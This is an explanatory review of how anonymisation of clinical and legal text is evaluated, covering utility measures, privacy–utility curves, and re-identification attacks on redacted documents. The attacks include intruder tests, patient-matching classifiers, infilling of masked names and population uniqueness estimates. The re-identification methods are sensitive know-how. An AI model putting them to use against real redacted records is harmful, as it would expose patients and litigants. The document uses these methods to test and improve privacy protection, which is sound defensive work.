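The most specific method is to list the facts that the study needs and look for each one in the anonymised text. In *Morpheus* (2026), a test of a de-identification tool for Greek clinical notes, 546 of 554 clinical abbreviations survived. The clinic can act on such a result, but the check covers only the facts that someone thought to list. Some facts disappear sooner than others. In *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026), rewriting removed interviewees' backgrounds much faster than the themes they discussed. Checking facts one at a time can also miss the loss of combinations. If 90% of notes keep the fracture and 90% keep the age band, as few as 80% may keep both.

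### Why precision is a poor substitute

Many evaluators report only precision, reasoning that a tool that masks few harmless words leaves a useful text. Pilán and colleagues used precision this way in their court benchmark, but weighted it by information content.

Suppose one tool masks only "Marian Tolley" and another masks all five spans that the annotator marked. Both have a precision of 100%, although the second also removes the age, the job, the island and the date. A tool that replaced the same five spans with false values would also have a precision of 100%. Pilán, Manzanares-Salor and colleagues (2024) point out in *Truthful Text Sanitization Guided by Inference Attacks* that precision and recall assess only the detection step. These measures cannot assess replacements, because a text has many acceptable replacements and no annotator could list them all.

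In October 2026, researchers in Norway and Spain published a utility measure that needs no human labels. They raise the objections already made to recall and point out that precision gives every term the same weight, whatever it means. Their measure uses neural language models to estimate how much utility anonymisation has removed. In experiments on document clustering (grouping texts by content), it matched the actual loss of utility more accurately than precision did, and it was more sensitive to how heavily a tool had masked the text.

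The *Text Anonymization Evaluator (TAE)*, a free Python package on PyPI, includes two measures of retained information. Text Preserved Information is the share of a text's information content that remains after masking. Text Preserved Similarity also gives partial credit for replacements close in meaning to the original. Suppose the terms in a note carry 40 bits, 10 of them in "Skerrin". Deleting the word leaves 30/40, or 75%. Replacing it with "a small island", which has a similarity of 0.6 to the original, retains 6 of the 10 bits, giving (30 + 6)/40, or 90%.

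These measures avoid the faults of human labels but, like weighted precision, they would count losing "osteoporosis" as a smaller loss than losing "Skerrin". Clustering is also an easy test, because the clinic's notes might still sort into fractures and asthma even if every age were removed.

### What anonymised input does to a language model

Many organisations anonymise text before sending it to a language model that runs elsewhere. Deußer, Hahnbück and colleagues (2026) measured how this affects the models' performance in *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models*. They gave five models 6,210 questions from 11 benchmarks, first as written and then with a numbered label in place of each detected entity, so that every "London" in a text became "LOC-1". Their software turned the labels back into the original words before scoring the answers. The table shows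 scores for two of the models on five of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | What it tests | GPT-4o mini | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| RGB | answering from retrieved documents | 0.80 → 0.32 | 0.82 → 0.38 |
| MMLU-Pro | academic and professional knowledge | 0.63 → 0.55 | 0.71 → 0.61 |
| MedQA | medical exam questions | 0.88 → 0.83 | 0.87 → 0.83 |
| MuSR | reasoning in several steps | 0.70 → 0.70 | 0.75 → 0.73 |
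| TruthfulQA | avoiding common misconceptions | 0.61 → 0.60 | 0.69 → 0.74 |

GPT-4o mini and Qwen both lost about 7 points on average over all 11 benchmarks, but more than half of that came from RGB. On the other ten, they lost an average of 2.7 and 3.2 points respectively. Each of the five models lost between 8% and 11% of its original score. Deußer and colleagues conclude that more capable models depend more on specific names, since the weakest model, Teuken-7B, lost only 2.3 points, but Teuken also had a lower original score.

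The number of names in a question does not explain the differences between benchmarks. RGB questions contain 79 entities on average and MuSR questions 67, yet MuSR scores hardly changed. This is likely because MuSR questions only require the model to tell one person or place from another, whereas RGB questions often require it to know which people and places they are.

A comparison of replacement methods fits this explanation. On MuSR, GPT-4o mini scored 0.73 with the original text, 0.70 with numbered labels, 0.58 with category labels such as "[CITY]" and 0.52 with a single marker for everything. Category labels and the single marker make different people look the same. Random strings and partly covered names such as "Lo\*\*\*\*" did about as well as numbered labels or slightly worse. Partly covered names also show an attacker the first letters. Telling the model that the text was anonymised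 made no difference. Deußer and colleagues ran these comparisons with only one model and three benchmarks.

Some of the losses came from hiding words that identify nobody. The tool replaced "Earth" and "Sun" in a question about eclipses, and the exchange rates in a question about whether the euro had risen, and the model got both wrong. A tool with fewer false alarms should therefore do less damage than these figures suggest. Some gains were accidental. In one medical question, the tool replaced three of the four possible answers with codes, and the model got full marks for choosing the only readable one, although the reference answer was a different option. All five models are well behind current ones, so the ranking of the methods is probably more useful than the exact scores.

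### Reading a privacy–utility curve

Neither a privacy score nor a utility score means much alone, because a method can be perfectly private by removing everything or perfectly useful by changing nothing. A privacy–utility curve plots each method, or each setting of a method, as a point with its privacy score on one axis and its utility score on the other.

One method dominates another if it is at least as good on both scores and better on at least one. The curve, also called the Pareto frontier, joins the points that no other point dominates. *Adaptive Text Anonymization* (Loiseau, Sileo and colleagues, 2026) reports these results for the court judgments. Privacy is the share of the spans marked by annotators that the method hid, and utility is similarity in meaning to the original.

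| Method | Privacy | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| OpenPII, a trained detector | 87.1 | 32.2 |
| DP-Prompt, a paraphraser that adds noise | 99.2 | 37.4 |
| Adversarial anonymisation with GPT-5 | 59.9 | 42.5 |
| Hand-written prompt with GPT-5 | 99.3 | 48.6 |
| Optimised prompt with Qwen3-30B | 92.3 | 56.2 |

The hand-written prompt dominates the first three methods, so on these figures a court has no reason to use any of them. The optimised prompt dominates OpenPII and adversarial anonymisation but not DP-Prompt, which hides more. Neither prompt dominates the other, so the curve runs through both. Moving from the optimised prompt to the hand-written one gains 7.0 points of privacy and loses 7.6 points of utility.

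To choose between the two methods on the curve, a court could first fix the lowest acceptable privacy score and then take the most useful method that reaches it. If it requires 99%, it has to use the hand-written prompt, and if 90% is enough, the optimised one is better. A dominated method can still make sense for reasons outside the two axes, such as speed or being able to run on the court's own computers.

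Any faults in the two scores also affect the curve. Here privacy means agreement with annotators, which is a poor guide to what an attacker with a search engine could find. The ranking of methods also changes with the kind of text. In *Subject-level Inference for Realistic Text Anonymization Evaluation* (2026), adversarial anonymisation gave the best balance on short online texts, but DeID-GPT, which uses a language model to mask identifiers, protected people better in court judgments.

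### Choosing a point on the curve

Most tools offer a single balance between privacy and utility. Loiseau and colleagues instead produce a set of prompts with different balances, from which the user picks one. The anonymiser is a language model that can run locally, and only its instructions change:

1. The search starts with a bare instruction to turn a text into an anonymised text. The model applies it to sample texts, and an evaluation program scores the results for privacy and utility.
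2. The same model reads the results and the scores and proposes a better instruction.
3. If the new instruction does better on a few samples, the software scores it on a separate validation set and adds it to the pool. It discards any instruction that another one dominates.
4. When the scores stop improving, the search continues with more detailed feedback that explains where a text failed.

The search uses 111 texts for training, 111 for validation and at most 1,500 model calls. Loiseau and colleagues ran it on five tasks, each with its own definitions of privacy and utility. The table gives the privacy score and then the utility score for Qwen3-30B.

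| Text | Privacy | Utility | Starting prompt | Optimised prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | attacker's three guesses miss the name | occupation still recognisable | 64.0 / 100 | 65.5 / 100 |
| Online comments | attacker gets a personal attribute wrong | words shared with the original | 12.6 / 92.4 | 22.5 / 94.4 |
| Court judgments | marked spans hidden | similar meaning | 36.2 / 54.0 | 92.3 / 56.2 |
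| Chatbot requests | identifiers removed | quality of the chatbot's answer | 82.3 / 72.1 | 98.0 / 79.3 |
| Medical exam cases | change in writing style | correct diagnosis | 3.5 / 58.6 | 24.6 / 45.9 |

The optimised prompt dominates the starting prompt on the first four tasks. On the medical cases, it lowered diagnostic accuracy by nearly 13 points to change the writing style, which would not stop a neighbour from recognising a patient. The utility test for biographies is too easy to help choose between the prompts, since both score 100. Even with the optimised prompt, the attacker was still right about more than three-quarters of the online comments.

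Each prompt is short enough for a clinic to read before using it, but the clinic has to supply the 222 sample texts with whatever labels its measures need. Loiseau and colleagues used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash for some of the scoring, so a clinic that copied their set-up would send some of its sample texts to an outside company.

Shen and colleagues set the strength of protection separately for each personal attribute. Their system, IntentAnony, has five levels (L0, L1, L2, L3 and BAN), which range from minimal changes to complete removal. A language model first infers why the person wrote the text, for example to share information or to present an identity, and lists the clues to each attribute. The system then uses a table to assign each attribute a level based on the setting and the purpose. If a text has several purposes, the strictest level applies. Finally, the model removes clues that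 the purpose does not need, and keeps or generalises the others.

If Marian Tolley asked an online forum how soon a woman of her age can drive after breaking a hip, people would need to know her rough age to answer, but not her job. The table could therefore list a low level for age and BAN for occupation. An organisation could in principle set these levels itself. Stricter levels reduce both the attacker's accuracy and the usefulness of the text.

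Shen and colleagues compared IntentAnony with adversarial anonymisation on two sets of Reddit-style texts. On the first, the attacker guessed 35.3% of attributes correctly after IntentAnony and 36.5% after adversarial anonymisation, with utility scores of 0.923 and 0.789, so IntentAnony did better on both measures. On the second, the attacker guessed 41.0% and 33.4%, with utility scores of 0.923 and 0.721, so IntentAnony kept more utility but hid fewer attributes. These utility scores have the bias towards word overlap described above, which favours a system that leaves most of the text unchanged. Income was again hard to hide, as the attacker guessed it correctly from 73.6% of the original texts in the first set and 74.5% of the anonymised ones.

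### Fifteen detectors on the same documents

Most studies measure detection, utility and re-identification on different texts, so their results cannot be plotted together. *The Text Beside the Image* (Maier, Hinrichs-Mayer et al., 2026), a preprint from Erlangen, Germany, measured all three on the same documents. Pseudonymisation replaces each identifier with a consistent stand-in. In an October newsletter post about the preprint, Maier (2026) called this "very safe" for clinical notes, provided that it combines enough detectors.

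The team ran 15 detectors, including Presidio, two clinical de-identification tools and eight language models. They recommend combining 13 of them and replacing every word that at least one flagged. They left out two language models that were much slower and did not improve detection. They made two versions of the text from the same flagged spans, one with placeholders and one with surrogates. To choose a surrogate, the software combines the name with a secret key in a one-way function. The same name always gets the same surrogate, and nobody can recompute the link without the key.

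| Documents | Person names replaced | Harmless words left alone |
|---|---|---|
| 400 German cardiology discharge letters | 99.98% | 86.9% |
| 1,268 court judgments | 99.6% | 85.0% |
| 5,994 news and other texts in three languages | 93.5% | 93.2% |
| 58,636 e-mails from the energy company Enron | 99.1% | 62.4% |

The right-hand column shows specificity, which looks better than precision when identifiers are rare. In a text with 20 identifying words and 980 harmless ones, a specificity of 87% means replacing 127 harmless words. Even with perfect recall, precision would be 20/147, or 14%.

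In the discharge letters, the union of the detectors missed one of 2,800 mentions of people. But 9.5% of the letters still contained a readable identifier of a type the system was supposed to replace, affecting 13.3% of the patients. More names remained in other texts, with at least one left in 47 of the court judgments and in 790 of the news and other texts. In the news and other texts, the detectors found only 87.8% of Arabic names.

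Maier and colleagues ran three attacks. The first matched the most frequent surrogates with the most common names on a public list. It recovered no identities in any of the four collections, apart from names the detectors had missed.

The second attack, linkage, compares the words around a surrogate with the words around each known person in other documents and ranks the candidates. On the e-mails, it put the right person first for 72.0% of the original mentions and 0.93% after replacement. An attacker trained on labelled examples reached 3.9%, while a random guess among 3,697 people would be right 0.03% of the time. Missed names made this attack easier. When the researchers replaced only words that two detectors agreed on, the names left readable rose from 152 to 1,816, and the success rate of untrained linkage rose to 5.1%. Maier therefore advises focusing on recall and "not on cleverer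 replacement".

Linkage almost never worked on the discharge letters, even with the names left in. It identified only 2.7% of people from the originals, because 56% of the people appear in a single letter and all discharge letters use similar wording. After replacement, the trained attacker got about one of 138 queries right, which is consistent with guessing. Maier and colleagues acknowledge that these low figures are due more to the letters than to the protection.

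The third attacker was the language model gpt-oss-120B, which had to choose the right name for a marked mention from a list of ten. On the discharge letters it scored 8.5% with surrogates and 12% with placeholders, close to the 10% expected from random guessing. On the court judgments it scored 11% with surrogates but 34% with placeholders, probably because it had memorised these public judgments in training and the false names interfered with its recall. Surrogates are not really safer, though, because an attacker can replace each one with "[PERSON]" and recover the placeholder version exactly.

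The conditions of the study limit its "very safe" conclusion. The hospital letters were already de-identified, so the researchers inserted artificial names and other identifiers and counted only those, treating any revealing detail already in the letters as harmless. They also left dates unchanged and did not score them, although dates made up 84.7% of the identifying words. The Skerrin note would therefore keep "3 March 2025". None of the attackers could search the web or use outside facts about a patient, such as a rare job or an accident that the neighbours saw. The study is good evidence that a large ensemble removes nearly all names from German discharge letters, but it does not show that nobody could recognise the patients.

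The usefulness of the letters depended more on false alarms than on the form of replacement. With surrogates, a program that extracts medications scored 0.371 on the original letters, 0.364 when at least eight of the 15 detectors had to agree on a word, and 0.346 when one was enough. Only the drop to 0.346 was statistically significant, but the program scored too low on the original letters for its results to show much. Another program, which sorts passages into sections of the letter, scored 0.749 on the originals and lost 0.072 with surrogates and 0.038 with placeholders.

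A named-entity recogniser's output on the placeholder letters agreed with its output on the originals at a score of only 0.004, compared with 0.611 for surrogates. The low score is mostly a measurement error, because the recogniser doesn't tag "[PERSON]" as a name and every placeholder therefore counted as a disagreement.

Surrogates also cause problems for research that follows patients over time. The software treats "Weber" and "Kay Weber" as different people, so one person can get several surrogates. Across documents, this affected 5.0% of people in the discharge letters, where the researchers had inserted the names, and 37.7% in the real e-mails. A clinic can merge more of these name variants, but then more patients who share a surname will also share a surrogate.

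## Attacks that pick a person from a list

Utility measures show how useful a redacted note still is to researchers, but not whether someone could identify the patient. One way to test this is to give an attacker the redacted Skerrin note and a list of the clinic's 200 patients, and see whether the attacker picks Marian Tolley.

The simplest attack needs no trained model. According to NAV's *Can text ever be truly anonymized legally?*, software can compare a redacted text with each document in a collection and link it to the one that shares the most words and phrases with it. This works if the collection contains the original. Otherwise the attacker has to reason from facts about the people on the list.

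### Human intruders

In 2021, Mozes and Kleinberg argued in *No Intruder, no Validity* that developers cannot know whether a tool protects people until someone has tried to identify them from its output. One of their examples is a sentence about Margaret Thatcher. Software has replaced her name, her country, her office and the dates she took and left it, but not her nickname, the "Iron Lady". Its recall is 83% because it has hidden five of six identifying details, but most British readers would still recognise her.

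Mozes and Kleinberg propose the motivated intruder test, which they took from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office. Someone plays an attacker trying to identify a person in the data. As d'Entremont and colleagues summarise the official guidance, this intruder is reasonably competent, can use the internet, libraries and public documents, and may question people who know more, but has no specialist knowledge and commits no crimes. Mozes and Kleinberg suggest recruiting intruders through an online platform, encouraging them to use search engines, and reporting the share of attempts that succeed.

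Kleinberg, Davies and Mozes (2022), in *Textwash*, ran such a test on their own anonymisation software. They paid 401 people to write new descriptions, because an intruder could have found a Wikipedia article by searching for one of its phrases. Each writer described a celebrity, a lesser-known person with a Wikipedia entry and an invented person. The software replaced identifying words with numbered placeholders. Then 366 other people read ten descriptions each, without a candidate list, and typed a name when they thought they recognised someone.

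Intruders identified the person in 18% of the celebrity texts, 2% of the texts about lesser-known people and 1% of those about invented people. Nobody can look up an invented person, so the 1% probably comes from names that the software missed. In a second study, with 20 celebrities and 222 intruders, the rate was 26%. Small details were often enough to identify someone. One intruder recognised the actor Daniel Craig from a remark that a film would be his last in a series, although the software had hidden the film's title and the character's name.

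The texts that revealed someone's identity did not contain rarer words than the others, and the software had removed only slightly less of their content (21% compared with 23%). A clinic could therefore not have picked out the risky texts with a simple statistic.

The scoring made the software look safer than it was. About three intruders read each text. The researchers scored each answer by how closely its letters matched the right name, and counted a text as identified only if the average score was above 0.75. If one intruder typed the right name and two others scored zero, the average would be 0.33 and the text would count as anonymous. By the standard in *No Intruder, no Validity*, anonymisation fails if even one intruder identifies the person. The intruders also earned only about 15 pence per text and worked before ChatGPT existed.

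The result of an attack depends on how much time and money the attacker has. d'Entremont and colleagues describe a test for the UK's Office for National Statistics in which researchers searched the web for about three hours for each of 50 people who had answered a survey. They matched 6 people to their records, and 12 after adding commercial data, and spent about £13 per person on data. In a later test on census results, staff claimed 81 identifications, of which 40 were correct, so testers need to verify every claim.

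Of those 81 claims, 59 concerned family or friends. The ethics board for the Google search study did not let the researchers look for people they knew. That rule is sensible for researchers, but on Skerrin it would exclude the neighbour who saw the ambulance. The clinic could ask a nurse who lives on the island, and who may already read the notes, what they can work out from the redacted version.

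Researchers have only partly adopted intruder tests. Ren, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *How do we measure privacy in text?*, reviewed 47 papers and found that the most common approach, used in 18 of them, was still to count the identifiers a tool had removed.

### A classifier with one label per person

Human tests are slow. In *Evaluating the disclosure risk of anonymized documents*, Manzanares-Salor, Sánchez and Lison (2024) replaced the intruder with a classifier, a model that gives each text one label from a fixed set. Here every label is a person. The published code, CRISES Research Group's *Text Re-Identification*, works as follows:

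1. The tester collects background text about each person on the list, such as a web page, and labels it with the person's name.
2. The software adds a second copy of each text in which a named-entity recogniser has masked what it found.
3. It trains a small encoder to guess hidden words in these texts, and then to name the person from passages of about 100 tokens.
4. The trained classifier reads the redacted documents. The share for which it picks the right person is the estimated re-identification risk.

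The example that comes with the code uses 50 well-known actors. The main part of each actor's Wikipedia article is the background text, and the opening summary is the document to redact. A random guess would be right 2% of the time.

| Version of the summaries | Right person picked |
|---|---|
| Original | 100% |
| Named-entity recogniser, three versions | 60%, 70% and 88% |
| Presidio | 74% |
| spaCy, another recogniser | 70% |
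| Masking based on word meanings, two settings | 48% and 26% |
| Masking by people | 10% |

Human masking was much safer than masking by any recogniser, but it still left five of the 50 actors identifiable. With so few texts, the true re-identification rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 22%. An evaluator who measured recall against the human masking would have given those five texts a perfect score.

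The example run probably overstates the danger to ordinary people. The summary and the rest of the article describe the same career, so the attacker has nearly everything that the redacted text could contain. Evert (2025), in *Deanonymisation risk*, calls such tests on Wikipedia pages artificial. The developers also chose the best version of the classifier by its accuracy on 30% of the spaCy-masked summaries, using answers that a real attacker would not have. The percentages therefore do not apply to clinic notes, but the comparison between tools is more useful because every tool was tested against the same attacker on the same texts.

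The classifier's 70% also cannot be compared with the 2% for lesser-known people in the *Textwash* study, because the human intruders in that study had no list of candidates and no article about each one.

### A hospital's own notes

*DIRI* (2024) is a similar test on real clinical notes. Morris and colleagues at Cornell Tech and Weill Cornell Medicine used records of heart failure patients from 2008 to 2018. Their attacker reuses the two-encoder model from the Wikipedia experiment, but replaces the information boxes with up to 14 fields from the header of each note, including the patient's record number, date of birth, address and sex.

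The researchers compared three de-identification tools. Philter uses rules and word lists, BiLSTM-CRF is an older kind of neural tagger developed for Dutch records, and ClinicalBERT is an encoder trained on clinical text. They redacted a large set of notes with each tool and trained a new attacker on most of them, with each note labelled with the correct patient. The attacker then tried to match redacted notes it had not seen to a database of several thousand patients. The researchers repeated this at different levels of masking to plot the attacker's accuracy against the share of text masked.

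With almost nothing masked, the attacker picked the right patient for about 90% of notes. Accuracy fell to about 40% once ClinicalBERT had masked 5% of the text. When ClinicalBERT had masked everything it could find, more than 20% of the text, the attacker still matched 9% of notes to the right patient. The other two tools, BiLSTM-CRF and Philter, protected patients less well at every level of masking, but the comparison is unfair to them. BiLSTM-CRF was used on text in the wrong language, and Philter gives no confidence scores, so the researchers masked the text it identified in random order instead of from most to least confident.

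About half of the correct matches on heavily masked notes relied on quasi-identifiers. In one note, the patient's age, sex and city were enough to identify them, because nobody else in the database shared all three.

Several features of the study make the 9% too high for an ordinary note and an ordinary outsider:

- **The choice of notes.** With the first note in each patient's file, the attacker was right only 5% of the time. The researchers then picked the note for each patient that contained the most header fields, and let the model read 512 tokens instead of 128. Accuracy on the training notes rose to 90%. The examples they print include laboratory reports that repeat the patient's name, address and record number, so a tool had many chances to miss something.
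- **The attacker's information.** A member of staff or someone who steals the patient register might have these demographic records, but a journalist would not. The header fields also include the date and type of the note itself, which even a stolen register might lack.
- **The list.** Everyone on it had heart failure. Weill Cornell's doctors handle about three million visits a year, so someone who knew only where the note came from would face far more candidates.

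Other features of the test make the measured re-identification rate too low. The attacker matched 10–30% of the lightly masked notes to the wrong patient, and about half of those notes still contained an address, a record number or a date of birth. Where a note contained a record number, a database search would have found the patient. The profiles also contain no jobs, relatives or accidents, so the attacker could not have used "the only vet" to find Marian Tolley.

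The 9% therefore does not estimate how many of the hospital's notes are at risk. The method is more useful for choosing a tool's masking threshold. For example, a hospital could set a limit of 1% on the notes an attacker may match, then train attackers at several masking levels to find the lightest one that meets it. On the notes in this study, that would mean masking well over 20% of the text. Each attacker took about ten hours to train on one graphics processor.

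### Settings that change the score

A longer list lowers the attacker's accuracy if the details left in the text fit several people. Suppose the redacted Skerrin note reveals only a woman in her fifties with a broken hip. If a list of 50 patients includes two such women, the attacker has a one in two chance of guessing correctly. If a list of 500 includes 20, the chance is one in 20. But if the note still mentions "the only vet on the island of Skerrin", a longer list does not protect Tolley.

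In *DP-IPI*, Baroud, Meisenbacher and colleagues (2026) measured both effects with the classifier attack on American hospital notes. Their tool finds indirect identifiers, such as family details or a prison record, and rewrites only those words using differential privacy. With the tool at its strongest setting, the attacker matched 26% of the rewritten notes when it had 50 candidates and 8% when it had 500. Guessing would match 2% and 0.2%, so the attacker did 13 times better than chance on the short list and 40 times better on the long one. A lower percentage on a longer list therefore doesn't indicate better anonymisation.

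The attacker picked the right patient more than 99% of the time with either list when the notes had only standard de-identification. This is an extreme case, because a language model had written the background text about each patient from the same note that the attacker had to match.

The tester also has to decide whether everyone in the redacted texts is on the list. The CRISES Research Group provides a list of about 2,000 actors that includes only 42 of the 50 actors in its test. The classifier can name only people on the list, so its accuracy cannot exceed 84%. The tester should also report accuracy for the 42 alone, so that no one mistakes this limit for protection from the redaction.

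Top-1 scoring counts an attack as successful only when the right person ranks first, so it gives a lower score than top-k scoring, which accepts any place among the first k. *DIRI* uses top-1 but points out that it can miss a risk when a parent and child have similar names and the same address. If the attacker picks the parent, the child's note counts as safe, although the family is now easy to find. Top-5 would be a fairer test against an attacker who can check five candidates, for example by telephoning them.

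Average accuracy over all notes can also understate the risk from an attacker who acts only on confident matches. Suppose an attacker matches 90 of 1,000 notes correctly, an accuracy of 9%, and 80 of those 90 are among the attacker's 100 most confident matches. An attacker who acts on only those 100 would be right 80% of the time. *Selective Linkage Precision for Released Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) scores attacks on only the matches the attacker chooses to make, for models that link medical images to written reports. A clinic should calculate both the accuracy over all notes and the accuracy on the most confident matches.

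Training on masked text makes an attacker stronger. A classifier trained only on complete texts learns to rely on names, which masked documents lack. CRISES Research Group reports that training on masked copies of the background texts works better than training on the originals, and that using both works best. A redaction tool will therefore look safer when tested against an attacker trained only on unmasked text.

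An outsider can often do this kind of training, because many redaction tools are public and anyone can run them on web pages about the candidates. *DIRI* trained its attacker on tens of thousands of notes redacted with the same tool, each labelled with the correct patient, which only an insider is likely to have. The clinic could run the test with each kind of training data and treat the two results as estimates for outside and inside attackers.

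### What has replaced these models

Both attacks use old models. *DIRI* describes its attacker as a large language model, but its two encoders date from 2019 and 2020 and have 125 million and 111 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Its developers expected future attackers to use models hundreds or thousands of times larger.

Current language models can attack redacted text without training on the candidates. *PrivMeSA* (2026) tests a medical assistant by having a language model read the messages about a patient's emergency visit and extract facts such as age, means of arrival, vital signs and main complaint. Ordinary software then counts how many of the 205,504 patients in a register have a matching visit. If ten or fewer do, the test treats the patient as re-identified, in line with a US government rule against publishing counts below 11. The number of matching patients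 is easier to explain to a hospital's lawyers than a classifier's accuracy. However, if the model gets one fact wrong, the search may exclude the right patient.

The classifier attack is still useful because it takes little compute, runs on a hospital's own computers and tests every tool the same way. Baroud and colleagues were still using it in September 2026. If it often picks the right patient, the redaction has failed against anyone with similar background knowledge. If it rarely does, the hospital should also attack the same texts with a current language model before relying on the result.

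## Attacks that recover the removed facts

Even without a list of patients, an attacker who finds the redacted Skerrin note can try to guess the missing words, or write down every fact about the patient that the remaining text suggests. Developers can run both attacks as tests because they can check each guess against the original text.

### Filling in the blanks

Charpentier and Lison (2025), in *Re-identification of De-identified Documents with Autoregressive Infilling*, built software that guesses masked spans with the help of a document collection, which stands for everything the attacker could read. Suppose the note now begins "█████, █████, █████ on the island of █████", and the collection includes a local newspaper article about the island's vet breaking her hip. The attack has four steps:

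1. A search program compares the whole redacted note with the collection and keeps the 100 closest documents.
2. The software cuts these documents into passages of about 600 characters. For one gap in the note, a neural search model ranks the passages by how likely they are to contain the missing words.
3. A language model reads the best passages and the text around the gap, and writes its guess into the note.
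4. The software repeats steps 2 and 3 for the next gap, with the earlier guesses in place, until it has filled them all.

If the first guess is "vet", the attack can search for the island's name in passages about a vet. A wrong first guess would misdirect the later searches.

Ordinary search models do badly at step 2 because they rely heavily on names, which the redaction has removed. Charpentier and Lison therefore trained their own on Wikipedia biographies with the names masked. For the gap in "the German city of █████", a useful passage to retrieve might be "Aachen is the westernmost city in Germany".

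The attacks targeted 298 Wikipedia biographies, the 127 test judgments from the court benchmark and 298 synthetic clinical notes about 85 invented patients. The table gives the share of gaps that a small language model, trained for this task, filled with exactly the original words.

| What the attacker's collection contains | Biographies | Court judgments | Clinical notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.3% | 0.8% | 18.3% |
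| General documents | 7.6% | 11.3% | 18.9% |
| Also the originals of the other texts | 9.6% | 14.3% | 42.3% |
| Also the original of this text | 80.1% | 66.0% | 90.9% |

Charpentier and Lison's summary says that an attacker can recover as many as 80% of masked spans. That figure is the result for biographies in the last row, where the attacker already has the original and does not need to guess, so it mostly measures how well the software finds and copies text. The last row is relevant to court judgments, whose originals are online. The other rows are a better guide for notes whose originals never leave the clinic.

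The results in those rows also depend on what the researchers put in the collection. For the court judgments, the general documents included a news article, a blog post and a court report about each case, which a language model had written from the judgment. The 11.3% therefore applies to cases that the press covered. In the clinical test, each patient had up to ten notes, so in the third row the attacker often had other notes about the same patient, which an employee might have but a journalist would not.

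Many of the gaps were also easy or unimportant. Without any documents, the model restored 51% of words like "first" and "second" in the biographies, but under 1% of people's names. In the court judgments, it recovered 0.8% of direct identifiers with general documents and 28.6% when the collection included the originals. In one Polish case with five gaps, it got none right with general documents. With the original in the collection, it restored the government agent's name and one date, but got the applicant's name and the case number wrong.

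Exact matching can hide partial answers that are useful to an attacker. For example, it would count "March 2025" as a failure if the original was "3 March 2025". Using general documents, a larger model, Mistral 12B, restored only 10.6% of the gaps in the court judgments exactly, but its average score for word overlap with the original was 47.4%.

Charpentier and Lison also tested whether the filled-in text helps to identify the person. Another model had to pick the right name from the 127 applicants. It picked correctly for 5.5% of the judgments with the gaps left open, 7.1% after infilling from general documents and 37.0% when the document collection included the original judgments. In this test, recovering a few dates and places from general documents did little to identify anyone.

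### Order, voting and reasoning

The software in that study filled the gaps in random order. Charpentier and Lison (2025), in *Stronger Re-identification Attacks through Reasoning and Aggregation*, tried other orders on the same court judgments, including one that starts with the gaps where the model's predictions are most certain. They also ran the attack in several orders and combined the guesses by adding up the model's probabilities for each one. Suppose three runs fill the same gap with "Skerrin" at 0.4, "Hallay" at 0.6 and "Skerrin" at 0.5. The attack chooses "Skerrin", with a total of 0.9, even though "Hallay" had the highest probability in any single run.

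They used two versions of the small open model Qwen3 4B, one that answers directly and one that first writes out its reasoning. The ranges cover the different orders and voting schemes.

| Attack | General documents | Originals included |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answers, one order | 10.5–12.1% | 36.8–44.7% |
| Direct answers, voting | 13.7–14.5% | 46.1–48.7% |
| Reasoning, one order | 12.9–14.5% | 51.3–55.0% |
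| Reasoning, voting | 13.9–15.3% | 53.9–57.2% |

Reasoning helped much more when the originals were available, perhaps because the model then had to work out which of many similar judgments matched the case. The reasoning model recovered up to 81.5% of direct identifiers with the originals. With general documents, the best attack recovered only 15.3% of the gaps and at most 7.5% of direct identifiers. Reasoning took about 25 times as long.

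The attacker's documents made more difference than any of these improvements. But Charpentier and Lison tested only one small model, and a current large one could recover much more about a case without any documents. Anyone using this test should first choose the attacker's documents, by searching for what is available about the people in the text, and report that collection with the result.

### Guessing facts instead of words

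Infilling needs visible gaps, so it does not work on a note that the clinic has rewritten as "A woman in her fifties broke a hip in a fall at home". An attribute-inference test instead uses a language model to infer the patient's age, job, home and so on, and compares the answers with the truth. The test can also detect facts that nobody thought to mask.

According to *SPARC* (2026), Staab and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2024 with 520 real Reddit profiles, which were too sensitive to publish. A later public collection, SynthPAI, contains over 7,800 comments that language models wrote in the role of invented people.

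An attacker's score also depends on general knowledge and on the form of the question. *BodhiPromptShield* (2026) describes software that hides sensitive values in a text before a language model processes it. Human readers could infer 24–53% of the hidden values unaided, while an attacker model choosing among four values of the same kind was right 60–67% of the time, compared with 25% for blind guessing. A tester should therefore also ask the attacker the same questions without the text, and count only the improvement from having the text as leakage.

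Counting correct guesses has the same weakness as recall, because it gives every fact equal weight. Population statistics can correct for that.

### How many people fit the remaining facts

Take a town of 40,000 people, half of them women, with birth dates spread evenly over 80 years. If sex and date of birth are independent, the number of people who fit is the population divided by the number of possible combinations:

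> sex and year of birth: 40,000 / (2 × 80) = 250 people
>
> sex and exact date of birth: 40,000 / (2 × 80 × 365) = about 0.7 people

A result below one means that most combinations fit nobody in the town. The person in the text does exist, however, so the attacker needs to know how likely it is that someone else fits too. Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2019), in *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models*, give formulas for this. If a fraction p of a population of n people has a given combination of values, then

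> chance that the person is unique = (1 − p)^(n − 1)
>
> chance that a match is correct = (1 − (1 − p)^n) / (n × p)

With the exact birth date, the probability p that a random person fits the known attributes is 1/58,400, and the person sought has a 50% chance of being unique. An attacker who finds one matching person has a 72% chance of having the right one. This is higher than 50% because a match can be correct even when other people also fit. With only the year of birth, the chance of a correct match falls to 0.4%.

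Rocher and colleagues estimate a 58% chance that Governor Weld was the only person with his ZIP code, birth date and sex, and a 77% chance that Sweeney's match was correct. If the medical records had also shown that he had five children, the match would have been 99.8% certain. They estimate that 15 demographic attributes would correctly identify 99.98% of Americans in any dataset.

Attributes are often related, as age and retirement are. If a fifth of the town's population is retired, the simple calculation gives 40,000 / 80 / 5 = 100 retired people born in any one year. The true number is closer to 500 for people born 76 years ago and close to zero for people born 30 years ago. Rocher and colleagues therefore use a statistical model that learns how common each value is and how strongly each pair of attributes is related. It can learn this from a 1% sample of the population.

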